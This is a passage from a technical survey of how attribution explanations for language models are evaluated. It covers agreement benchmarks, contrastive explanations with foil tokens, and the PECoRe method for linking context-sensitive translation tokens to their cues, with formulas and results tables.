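Starting from a known token may also make results look too good. Sarti and colleagues compared explanations of tokens that annotators had marked with explanations of tokens that their own method had found. Agreement with people was lower for the tokens the method had found, and the drop was larger on the two datasets that most resembled the model's training examples. They took this as a sign that the usual practice may overestimate plausibility on familiar material. But part of the drop must come from mistakes in finding the tokens, so the comparison does not show how large the overestimate is.

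Finally, a test that ends after one prediction has no model-generated text in its input. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much attribution such text receives, using 120 short questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. On average, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. The usual test therefore omits a large share of what an explanation has to account for, even in short answers.

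### What the one-step test does well

The features that make the test narrow also make it good for comparing attribution methods. Every method explains the same prediction for the same sentence and is scored against the same labels, so any difference in scores must come from the methods. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on a new set of 29,000 agreement examples, using only those where the model preferred the correct verb. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the subject for two of the paper's models.

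| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient norm | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP is a variant of relevance propagation that also traces how the model computed its attention weights, which the standard version treats as fixed. It was the best method on Llama but third on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit was best. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, but it is a reason not to choose a method for one model because it worked on another. The reversal would be hard to detect in a test where the models had also written different texts.

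The labels come from an explicit rule, so other researchers can check them. Arras and colleagues found that Ferrando and colleagues had labeled the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different one. In a sentence like "The report says that the keys to the cabinet are", that rule would mark "report" instead of "keys". Ferrando and colleagues had reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on the small GPT-2, whereas Arras and colleagues measured 0.81. Arras and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the labels, although they also removed invalid and trivial sentences. Ferrando and colleagues' 2023 agreement results are therefore probably too low.

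Known answers also let researchers test the metrics themselves. One metric was based on the assumption that the subject should get a positive score and every other word a zero or negative one. On GPT-2 small, four of the five methods scored worse than random on this metric, including the two that ranked the subject best. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong, though without reliable labels they might have blamed the methods instead.

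Even Sarti and colleagues began with a controlled test of this kind. Before running their whole procedure, they explained the tokens that annotators had already marked, to judge the attribution methods separately from the search for tokens. The one-step test checks one component well, but its results mislead when people read them as a measure of how plausible a model's explanations are in general.

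### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

One-step evaluation is still common. Arras and colleagues built their agreement dataset in 2025 because they knew of no properly constructed public dataset with natural sentences. In 2026, Pramanik and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer in their own benchmark. Nguyen observes that many attribution methods for language models are still designed around the probability of the next token, and Pan and colleagues describe the use of these methods on complex, longer outputs as underexplored.

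Other recent work starts from longer outputs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats a one-token output as a degenerate case because its method is designed to follow influence between generated tokens. Its experiments use three datasets that require several steps of retrieval and reasoning. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces evidence across the turns of a conversation and scores the result against turns labeled as the true sources. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as its unit and evaluates plausibility and faithfulness separately.

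These studies cover more text, but usually with coarser labels. Liang and colleagues explain a complete response with one set of scores. In some of their tasks, the response depends on facts hidden in a long, mostly irrelevant text, so they can check whether the explanation finds those facts. They report no such check for their mathematics problems, where they instead mask the highest-scoring words and measure how much less probable the response becomes. This tests faithfulness and involves no human judgement about the evidence.

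## Asking why this token instead of another

The agreement test can compare "is" with "are", but most tokens have no such obvious alternative, so the researcher has to supply one, called the foil. To explain why the model generated a token instead of the foil, a contrastive explanation scores each input token by how much it contributes to the difference between the two.

### One word, several reasons

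Yin and Neubig applied this idea to language models with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient × input gave its highest score to "from". This makes some sense because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing" here, which rules out most of the vocabulary. But "from" fits "crying" and "walking" equally well, so it does not explain why the model preferred "barking" to those words.

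The explanation for "barking" highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying", because dogs bark but rarely cry. It highlighted "stop" when the foil was "walking", because people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. Each explanation leaves out the reasons that the two words share and shows only what favors "barking" over the foil.

If one annotator marks "dog" as the explanation for "barking" and another marks "stop", they may have had different alternatives to "barking" in mind. Naming the alternative, or foil, gives them the same question to answer.

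The relevant evidence can also be in text the model has already written. In one of Yin and Neubig's translation examples, a model translated "your" as the formal French "votre". An explanation without a foil highlighted only English words. An explanation with the informal "ton" as the foil also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words that began the model's translation.

### The formulas

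Let $q(y_t \mid x)$ be the model's output, such as the logit, for the chosen token $y_t$, and $q(y_f \mid x)$ its output for the foil. The two gradient methods start from the gradient of the difference:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values, and contrastive gradient × input multiplies by the embedding:

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

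Contrastive erasure compares how much each of the two outputs drops when $x_i$ is missing:

$$S^*_{E}(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x \text{ without } x_i)\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x \text{ without } x_i)\big)$$

Suppose that removing words from the prompt about the dog lowers the logits by these made-up amounts, where a negative number means a rise.

| Word removed | Drop for "barking" | Drop for "crying" | Drop for "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
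|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The column for "barking" shows the plain erasure scores, and "from" has by far the highest. The score for "from" against either foil is zero because all three verbs need it equally.

For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score is the chosen token's plain score minus the foil's, so swapping the two tokens reverses every sign. The gradient norm takes absolute values after the subtraction, so it gives the same scores for "barking instead of crying" as for "crying instead of barking".

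A plain explanation depends on whether it explains a token's logit or its log-probability. When Nguyen explained the same tokens both ways, the two rankings of the prompt had a correlation of only 0.57. A log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting one token's score from another's cancels that term, so logits and log-probabilities give the same contrastive explanation, though raw probabilities still give a different one.

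### The grammar test

Yin and Neubig tested these methods on BLiMP sentence pairs, using a rule for each of five grammatical phenomena to find the cue.

| Phenomenon | Example, with chosen word and foil | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help herself/himself | Katherine |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses/picture | respected |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice | this |
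| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have often/ever slowed | Even |
| Subject-verb agreement | A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | sketch |

The negative polarity rule is questionable. "Ever" is wrong in that sentence because no "not" or similar word comes before it, and an attribution method cannot score a missing word.

The next table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the cue for three of the eleven sentence sets in the results. GPT-2 is the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and GPT-Neo is a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters.

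| Sentences | Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender, cue 2.9 tokens back on average | Gradient norm | 0.478 | 0.809 | 0.622 | 0.815 |
| | Gradient × input | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| | Erasure | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.903 |
| Verb with an attractor, cue 3.9 tokens back | Gradient norm | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
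| | Gradient × input | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.591 |
| | Erasure | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.400 | 0.544 |
| Determiner and noun, cue 1 token back | Gradient norm | 0.598 | 0.406 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| | Gradient × input | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.380 | 0.371 |
| | Erasure | 0.604 | 0.363 | 0.543 | 0.811 |

Random rankings scored 0.718, 0.494 and 0.449 on the three sets for GPT-2, so some of the plain explanations did worse than chance.

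Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, using a foil helped more the farther the cue was from the prediction. On GPT-2, across all eleven sets and three methods, the contrastive version won all 21 comparisons in which the cue was at least two tokens back on average. It lost 10 of the 12 in which the cue was usually right next to the prediction. One likely reason is that plain explanations often highlight the preceding word whatever the model predicts, which happens to be correct when that word is the cue. This cannot be the whole reason, because contrastive erasure did worse than random on the adjacent determiners.

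On GPT-Neo, the contrastive version did better in only 18 of the 33 comparisons, and distance had little effect on how often it did. Adding a foil improved erasure on nine of the eleven sets but gradient × input on only three. A foil therefore helps on average, but how much depends on the model and the method.

### Predicting what the model will write

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict GPT-2's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a text and two possible next words, such as "black" and "green", and picked the one they thought the model had preferred. They made 4,000 judgements on 20 word pairs. The model had chosen the correct word in half the cases, so students could not do well by always picking the correct word.

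| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

The gain from using a foil is small. With 800 judgements per condition, students gave 13 more correct answers for gradient × input and 12 more for erasure. The paper's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.050, which is the usual threshold for significance. When GPT-2 was wrong, students did only slightly better than chance, even with contrastive explanations.

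Students rated contrastive erasure useful far more often than plain erasure, but they were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate with it.

### Finding distinctions nobody listed

In both tests, someone had to choose the foils in advance. Yin and Neubig also used thousands of foils to discover which distinctions a model makes. For a chosen word such as "he", they took 500 sentences and computed contrastive explanations against each of the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items. A foil's scores across all 500 sentences form a profile of the context that separates it from "he". A clustering algorithm then grouped foils with similar profiles.

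For "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "man", one contained "fruit", "ship", "glass" and "water", which are mostly inanimate things. The words close to "fruit" in the model's embeddings were foods such as "tomato" and "vegetables", so the clusters reflect something other than general similarity. For "black", one group contained colours and another contained words like "Asian" and "Italian". These groups correspond to two meanings of "black" that the researchers had not specified beforehand.

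The explanations also revealed evidence that an annotator might overlook. When GPT-2 predicted "he" rather than a man's name, an earlier mention of that name counted in favour of the pronoun.

An evaluator could use such groups to decide which foils to test for a given token. But people have to read each group carefully to work out what its words have in common. The inanimate group for "man" also contained "mouse", and one group for "five" consisted of common words such as "the", "to" and "in". The method also requires five million explanations for each chosen word, and Yin and Neubig left out erasure because it would have taken too much computation.

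### When a foil makes little difference

The cues in the grammar test explain why the model chose one form over another. For example, "Katherine" explains why the model wrote "herself" instead of "himself", but a plain explanation of "herself" also has to cover why a pronoun comes next at all. The test therefore scored plain explanations on a question they were not designed to answer.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis et al., 2023) collected human rationales for both questions. Annotators read 100 short biographies and marked the words that showed why a person was, for example, a surgeon. In a separate setting, they marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician (the foil). They marked eight words on average without a foil and four with one. In one surgeon's biography, "medical degree" was part of the rationale only without the foil,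 presumably because physicians have medical degrees too.

Human rationales agreed about as well across the two settings as within one. Eberle and colleagues then compared them with explanations of three models they had trained to classify occupations. The models' contrastive and plain rationales matched the human ones almost equally well, with agreement scores differing by at most 0.06 over all classes. The researchers concluded that people do not necessarily explain things contrastively.

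The scoring may have hidden part of the difference. For each biography, the researchers selected as many of the model's top words as people had marked, so they cut a plain explanation to four words when comparing it with a four-word human rationale. This removed length, the most obvious difference between the two kinds of human rationale.

The result for models probably does not apply to text generation. Eberle and colleagues used only five occupations, and a word that supports "dentist" usually counts against the other four, so a plain explanation is already partly contrastive. With two classes, positive and negative sentiment, plain and contrastive explanations had a correlation above 0.99. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and much of the evidence for one token also supports many others. For example, "from" supports every verb ending in "-ing".

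Differences between the models in the study also fit this account. On the biographies, the correlation between plain and contrastive scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, which picks from a list of labels, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes the label as text. GPT-2, used as a classifier, was in between. The models differ in other ways too, but Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are most useful for generative models.

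The human result is more likely to generalize, since it concerns how people respond to a question. If annotators mark different amounts of text with and without a foil, a test of contrastive explanations needs labels collected for the same contrast.

### Who chooses the foil?

As the alternative to "barking", a researcher could choose "crying", "walking", the model's second most likely token or the token the model would have written without part of the context. A reader may have a different alternative in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing them, but he explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

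In their experiment, 200 people read 15 short stories about everyday events, such as someone opening a window in a hot room. One group chose the alternative that a person asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The chosen alternatives correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness to the actual event (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58).

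A model's second most likely token is a forecast of what could come next, so it may be a poor guess at a reader's foil. The experiment was not about generated text, but it is a good reason to show annotators the foil instead of leaving them to infer one. Asking another language model to infer the foil is also risky, because the four models in the study picked people's most common foil in only 5 to 12 of the 15 stories.

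A further problem with longer outputs is that a suitable foil may not exist. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain models' mistakes on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks that use tools. They looked for the first token at which a response went wrong and a foil that would correct the response. They found a usable pair for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17.0% to 20.8% on the other benchmarks. On three of the four benchmarks, the most common obstacle was failure to find a suitable foil.

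The choice of foil made less difference when several were acceptable. Tan and colleagues tried three more pairs of tokens in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

In one of their examples, a model's mistake complicates the plausibility test. A user asked for a travel plan without commas, and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the request is evidence for the foil, "and", so it should lower the comma's score. A larger model's explanation showed this effect, but the small model's did not. Anyone who expected "commas" to stand out would call the small model's explanation implausible, even though the missing effect may be why the model wrote the comma.

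### Foils longer than one token

A single word can consist of several tokens, and the foil may have more of them than the chosen word. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this in speech translation. English "curious" can become feminine "curiosa" or masculine "curioso" in Italian, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of a speaker's audio led the model to choose one over the other.

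Conti and colleagues first had to compute a probability for each complete word. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can give too high a result, because the same tokens may begin a longer word. For example, the masculine "professore" also begins the feminine "professoressa". They corrected for this by accounting for whether a new word or punctuation follows.

They then found a problem with subtracting probabilities. If the chosen word is much more likely than the foil, the foil's probability is too small to affect the difference. These made-up numbers show what happens when a method hides parts of the audio.

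| Part of the audio hidden | Probability of "curiosa" | Probability of "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.01 | – | – |
| The word "curious" | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.593 | 0 |
| A cue to the speaker's gender | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.220 | 0.035 |

The difference score is the drop for "curiosa" minus the drop for "curioso". It ranks the word "curious" first, although hiding it makes both translations four times less likely and so favours neither. The relative score, which Conti and colleagues used instead, measures the change in the chosen word's share of the two probabilities:

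$$r = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} \qquad\qquad \text{relative score} = r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{hidden}}$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_f$ are the probabilities of the chosen word and the foil. The method computes the share $r$ once with the full audio and once with part of it hidden. Each share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. For single tokens, a difference in logits also depends only on that ratio, so it avoids the same problem.

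In Conti and colleagues' English-to-French test, difference scores had a correlation of 0.93 with plain scores, so adding a foil hardly changed the explanation. For relative scores the correlation was 0.33. They then hid the 5% of the audio with the highest relative scores. Among the cases where the model still produced one of the two gendered forms, this turned more than 70% of feminine words masculine but only about 30% of masculine words feminine, possibly because the model uses the masculine by default. These tests concern faithfulness, and Conti and colleagues did not compare the explanations with human judgements.

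### After two continuations diverge

A foil can also be a phrase. Suppose the model continues the prompt about the dog with "barking at the neighbours", and the foil is "walking into the road". For a chosen continuation $y$ and a foil $y'$, one can compare the total log-probabilities:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

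The output and the foil share the prompt $x$, so an attribution method can score each prompt token for its effect on the difference between them. The generated tokens are harder to handle because the two continuations can contain different earlier words. For example, the model predicts "at" after "barking" but "into" after "walking". Comparing "at" with "into" after "barking" contrasts the output with "barking into", which is not the foil. If each continuation keeps its own earlier words, the two predictions have different inputs, since "barking" appears in only one of them.

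The totals also depend on factors unrelated to the intended question. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a four-token phrase is 16 times as likely as an eight-token phrase only because it is shorter. Dividing by length corrects for this, but the result then measures average predictability. Replacing "neighbours" with "postman" would also change the total without affecting the choice between barking and walking.

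Nguyen distinguishes two ways to test an explanation of a longer output. After changing the prompt, a researcher can either recompute the probability of the original text or have the model generate new text. Recomputing lets the researcher compare two fixed continuations, even if the model would no longer write either. Generating new text shows what the model would write, but that text may match neither continuation.

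The contrast is clearest at the first token where the continuations differ, because everything before it is the same. Tan and colleagues compare single tokens at such a point, but this comparison misses mistakes that build up over several steps. They suggest extending the method to phrases or whole reasoning steps.

### Contrasts between whole responses

Another approach is to describe the kind of response that would count as different, without writing it in advance. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for a small change to the prompt that produces such a response. The user supplies a function $g$ that scores, for example, how strongly the new response contradicts the original. The task is then to find a prompt $x$ that differs as little as possible from the original $x_0$:

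$$\text{minimize } f(x_0,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \mathrm{LLM}(x_0), \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

Here $f$ measures the change to the prompt and $\delta$ is the required score. The search masks parts of the prompt, has another model fill the gaps and runs the language model on the edited prompt. In one example, a Llama model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When "right-wing" was removed from the question, the model's new answer contradicted the first.

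On 500 prompts from a collection of moral questions, the main version of the method found a contradictory response in 58% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and on how many words it replaced at a time. It found a less preferable response in 88% to 95%.

One could treat the changed words as a rationale and compare them with words that people mark, but they come from a single successful edit, and other edits might work just as well. In another example, the method replaced "worst" with "most important" in a question about the worst part of the model's job, so the new answer may be due as much to the added words as to the missing one. Luss and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the edited prompts stayed close to the originals, and did not collect human rationales.

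*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) links single words in a prompt to a score for the generated output. For the prompt "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that", a LLaMA model's output scored 6 out of 100. The explanations were "is", "the", "Bell", "of" and "foreign", each of which brought the score to zero. Few readers would pick "is" or "of", and because the starting score was so low, some of these effects may be due to chance.

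## Finding which generated tokens to test and linking them to their cues

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher chose both the token to explain and the foil. In 2023, Sarti and colleagues designed PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), a procedure that finds both by comparing a model's predictions with and without part of its input (the context). It first searches a generated text for context-sensitive tokens, whose predictions change markedly without the context. It then links each of these tokens to the context words that influenced it. An evaluator can compare the linked pairs with pairs that people have marked.

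Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on translation, using the preceding sentences as context. English "they" can become "ils" or "elles" in French, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in an earlier sentence.

### Scoring one text twice

In the paper's main example, a model translates a question about whether some people are at a hotel. When given the preceding sentence, it writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with the feminine "elles". Without that sentence, it writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine "ils". The word order also differs, so comparing the two translations position by position would match "Sont" with "Ils" and exaggerate the effect of the context.

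PECoRe avoids this by keeping the text fixed. The model generates a translation with the context, then processes that same translation again without it. At each position, the researcher records the probability of every possible next token in both runs:

$$P_{\text{ctx}}(v) = P(v \mid x, y_{<i}, C) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{no}}(v) = P(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $C$ is the context, $x$ is the current sentence and $y_{<i}$ is the translation so far. After "Sont-", the two runs differ only in whether the model has the context. Without the context, its next word would be "ils", giving "Sont-ils à l'hôtel?", a sentence the model did not write in either setting.

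This comparison requires a model that works normally without context. Otherwise, a shift in its predictions might come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) made the same kind of comparison earlier, using one model for both runs so that differences between models could not affect the result. Sarti and colleagues also used one model for both runs, and trained their models on examples with zero to four preceding sentences.

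### Four measures of the shift

Suppose that only three words can follow "Sont-", with these made-up probabilities.

| Next word | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| elles | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ils | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| any other word | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Three measures look only at the token $y$ that the model wrote:

$$\text{difference} = P_{\text{ctx}}(y) - P_{\text{no}}(y) \qquad \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y) + P_{\text{no}}(y)} \qquad \text{P-CXMI} = \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no}}(y)}$$

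For "elles", the difference is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and P-CXMI is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The fourth measure, the KL divergence, adds up the changes over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no}}(v)}$$

This gives 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × (−0.98) + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.78.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) introduced P-CXMI (pointwise contextual cross-mutual information) with the same sign as the formula above, so a positive score means that the context made the token more likely. The formula in Sarti and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign and would give "elles" a score of −1.79. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign, because selecting the highest scores under the opposite sign would pick the tokens that the context made less likely.

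The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI rank tokens in the same order because both depend only on how many times more likely the context makes the token. They can still flag different tokens when the cut-off depends on the average score, since the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 and P-CXMI has no upper limit.

The KL divergence does not depend on which token the model sampled. The next table shows what the scores would be for each of the three words if the model had sampled it.

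| Word written | Difference | Likelihood ratio | P-CXMI | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elles | 0.5 | 0.857 | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| ils | −0.5 | 0.273 | −0.98 | 0.78 |
| any other word | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |

A high KL divergence therefore shows that the context changed the model's predictions at this step, but not that it made the word in the text more likely. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a study on detecting AI-generated text, explains that the KL divergence is the average log-probability gain over all candidate tokens, weighted by each token's probability given the context. This equals the average P-CXMI of tokens sampled from the model given that context.

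The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping them in the example gives 0.61 instead of 0.78. It has no upper limit, so a name that is likely with the context and almost impossible without it can get a very high score. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare predictions under a prompt that contains a user's identity with those under a neutral one. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two. It gives the same value in either order and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. In the example it is 0.16.

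Sarti and colleagues mentioned the simple difference as an option and tested the other three measures. They also tested total context saliency, the share of all gradient-based attribution that goes to words in the context. This measures how much the model uses the context for a token, but not whether the model would have produced the same token without the context.

### From a flagged token to its cues

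Sarti and colleagues flagged tokens that scored more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average, their usual cut-off. PECoRe then explains each flagged token with a contrastive attribution method. The foil is the token the model predicts without the context, so for "elles" the method explains why the model wrote it instead of "ils". Choosing the foil this way requires no list of alternatives and no guess about what a reader has in mind.

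For the main attribution method, the gradient norm, Sarti and colleagues tried two targets. The first was the difference between the probabilities of "elles" with and without the context. The probability without the context does not depend on the context words, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. For those words, this target therefore gives the same scores as using only the probability of "elles" with the context.

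The second target was the KL divergence, which does bring in the foil. Because the probabilities must always add up to one, its gradient with respect to a context word $c$ simplifies to

$$\nabla_c D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no}}(v)} \, \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

In the example, this is 1.79 times the gradient of "elles" minus 0.98 times the gradient of "ils". A context word scores highly if changing it would move probability between the two pronouns. Words whose probability the context does not change drop out of the sum, and no one has to specify "ils" as the foil.

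The method also scores words in the current sentence, but PECoRe keeps only the scores for words in the context and applies the same kind of cut-off to them. The context can include French as well as English. Most of the models in the study translated the preceding sentences before the current one, so a cue could be in text the model itself had written.

Sarti and colleagues also tried two versions of attention weights. One averaged the weights over all of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights. The other used only the head that agreed best with the human labels on each dataset. The second version is a best case, because someone analysing unlabeled text would not know which head to choose.

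### Translations that need an earlier sentence

Scoring both steps requires a dataset that labels the context-sensitive words in the translation and the cues that explain them. Sarti and colleagues knew of only one such dataset, SCAT, a collection of English and French film and television subtitles. Its creators used rules to find French translations of "it" and "they", and annotators marked the words that helped them choose the pronoun.

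Some examples were unusable. In one, the "it" inside "hit" was marked as a pronoun. Others had cues only in the current sentence, so removing the context would not affect those cues. The researchers kept 250 of the 1,000 test examples, all with cues in earlier sentences, and called this set SCAT+. In one SCAT+ example, a speaker says she loathes a song, and someone later asks, "How does it haunt you?" The French translation uses "elle" for "it" because "chanson", the word for "song", is feminine.

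The other 400 examples came from DiscEval-MT, a set of short handcrafted texts that test either pronouns or word choice. For example, "Hand me that bow" should become "Passe-moi cet arc" after a sentence about shooting, but "Passe-moi ce ruban" after one about wrapping. Each text has a partner that requires a different translation, and the words that differ between the two translations are the context-sensitive ones. Two annotators marked the cues, and their markings overlapped by 97% for pronouns and 90% for word choice.

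Sarti and colleagues tested two sizes of OpusMT, an English-French model, and mBART-50, a larger model that translates into 50 languages. They trained each on 242,000 translation examples with varying amounts of context, then on 11,000 pronoun examples from SCAT's training set. The table shows how often the translation contained the labeled word. The last column counts only cases where the model produced that word with the context but not without it.

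| Model | Examples | Before training | After training | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT Small | SCAT+ | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| | DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| | DiscEval-MT, word choice | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| OpusMT Large | SCAT+ | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| | DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| | DiscEval-MT, word choice | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
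| mBART-50 | SCAT+ | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| | DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| | DiscEval-MT, word choice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.52 instead of 0.26 for mBART-50 on SCAT+ before training, so that model's improvement is uncertain.)

The largest gains were on SCAT+, which resembles the training data most closely. Training barely improved word choice.

A model can translate a word correctly without using the context. OpusMT Large got 83% of the SCAT+ words right, but for 25% of all examples it produced the right word both with and without the context. Sarti and colleagues attribute such cases to defaults like the masculine pronoun or a word's most common meaning. There is little context use to find when explaining these words, so they paid particular attention to the examples in the last column. For word choice, this leaves fewer than 40 examples for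 OpusMT Large, so those results are based on very little data.

### Which measure finds the labeled tokens?

Sarti and colleagues scored the flagged tokens against the labels with macro F1, which averages the F1 for the few labeled tokens and the F1 for the many unlabeled ones, with equal weight. This makes scores look higher than they would with ordinary F1. If two of a text's 40 words are cues, a method that selects nothing gets an F1 of 0 for cues and 0.97 for the other words, so its macro F1 is about 0.49. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean that the method found nothing. The researchers also included a random baseline that flagged tokens as often as they were labeled.

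The paper and its appendices plot macro F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve for all the models but don't give the values. The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI did well on examples that the model translated correctly only with the context. They did worse on the full datasets, especially for word choice. Part of this drop occurs because the labels mark words that a reader needs the context to choose, whether or not the model used it. For example, if a model writes "il" mainly because it defaults to the masculine, removing the context has little effect, so the measures can miss "il" even though it is labelled context-sensitive.

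KL divergence matched or outperformed the measures based on a single token. Sarti and colleagues concluded that changes in the probabilities of the other candidates also help detect context-sensitive tokens. Total context saliency did poorly. A model can draw heavily on earlier sentences for a word it would have written anyway, so total use of the context does not reliably predict which words would change without it.

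*A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations* (2024), a study of chat translation, provides separate evidence that these shifts are meaningful. It computed P-CXMI for human reference translations. The model translated better with the context than without it when the score was positive, and worse when the score was negative. This result is for whole sentences, so it does not show that the scores identify the right words within them.

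### Correct flags that counted as errors

The context-sensitive tokens that annotators had left unmarked include French words for "you". French has a formal "you" ("vous") and an informal one ("tu" or "toi"), and a translator should use the same one throughout a conversation. In one SCAT+ example, the context says that a demon "wants you", with "vous" in the French. The next sentence ends with "sans vous" ("without you"), and the measures flagged that "vous". In another example, a threat in the context uses "tu", and the measures flagged the "toi" that follows.

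All of these counted as errors because SCAT labels only the pronouns for "it" and "they". Sarti and colleagues therefore regard their scores for the first step as a lower bound. That is reasonable for precision, but they do not report how many false alarms were of this kind.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* had already found formality in a similar way. It computed P-CXMI for translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages and looked for patterns among the highest-scoring words. Besides pronouns and formality, the patterns included repeated terms, words that English leaves out but the other language needs, and verb forms, which, according to the paper, earlier work had not addressed. For example, Spanish has several past-tense forms where English has one, and the choice can depend on earlier sentences. The researchers did not have to decide in advance which words to examine,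 but they still had to name the patterns, so their expectations could still influence what they found.

The search has to cover every generated token, because the kind of word that shifts depends on the information in the context. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) measured the KL divergence between a model's predictions with and without additional visual context, for each token of its answers to visual tasks. The divergence was large for words such as "left" and "bench" and for quantities, and nearly zero for function words. In the French examples, however, the words that depend on context are often function words like "elles" and "vous", which a search limited to content words would miss.

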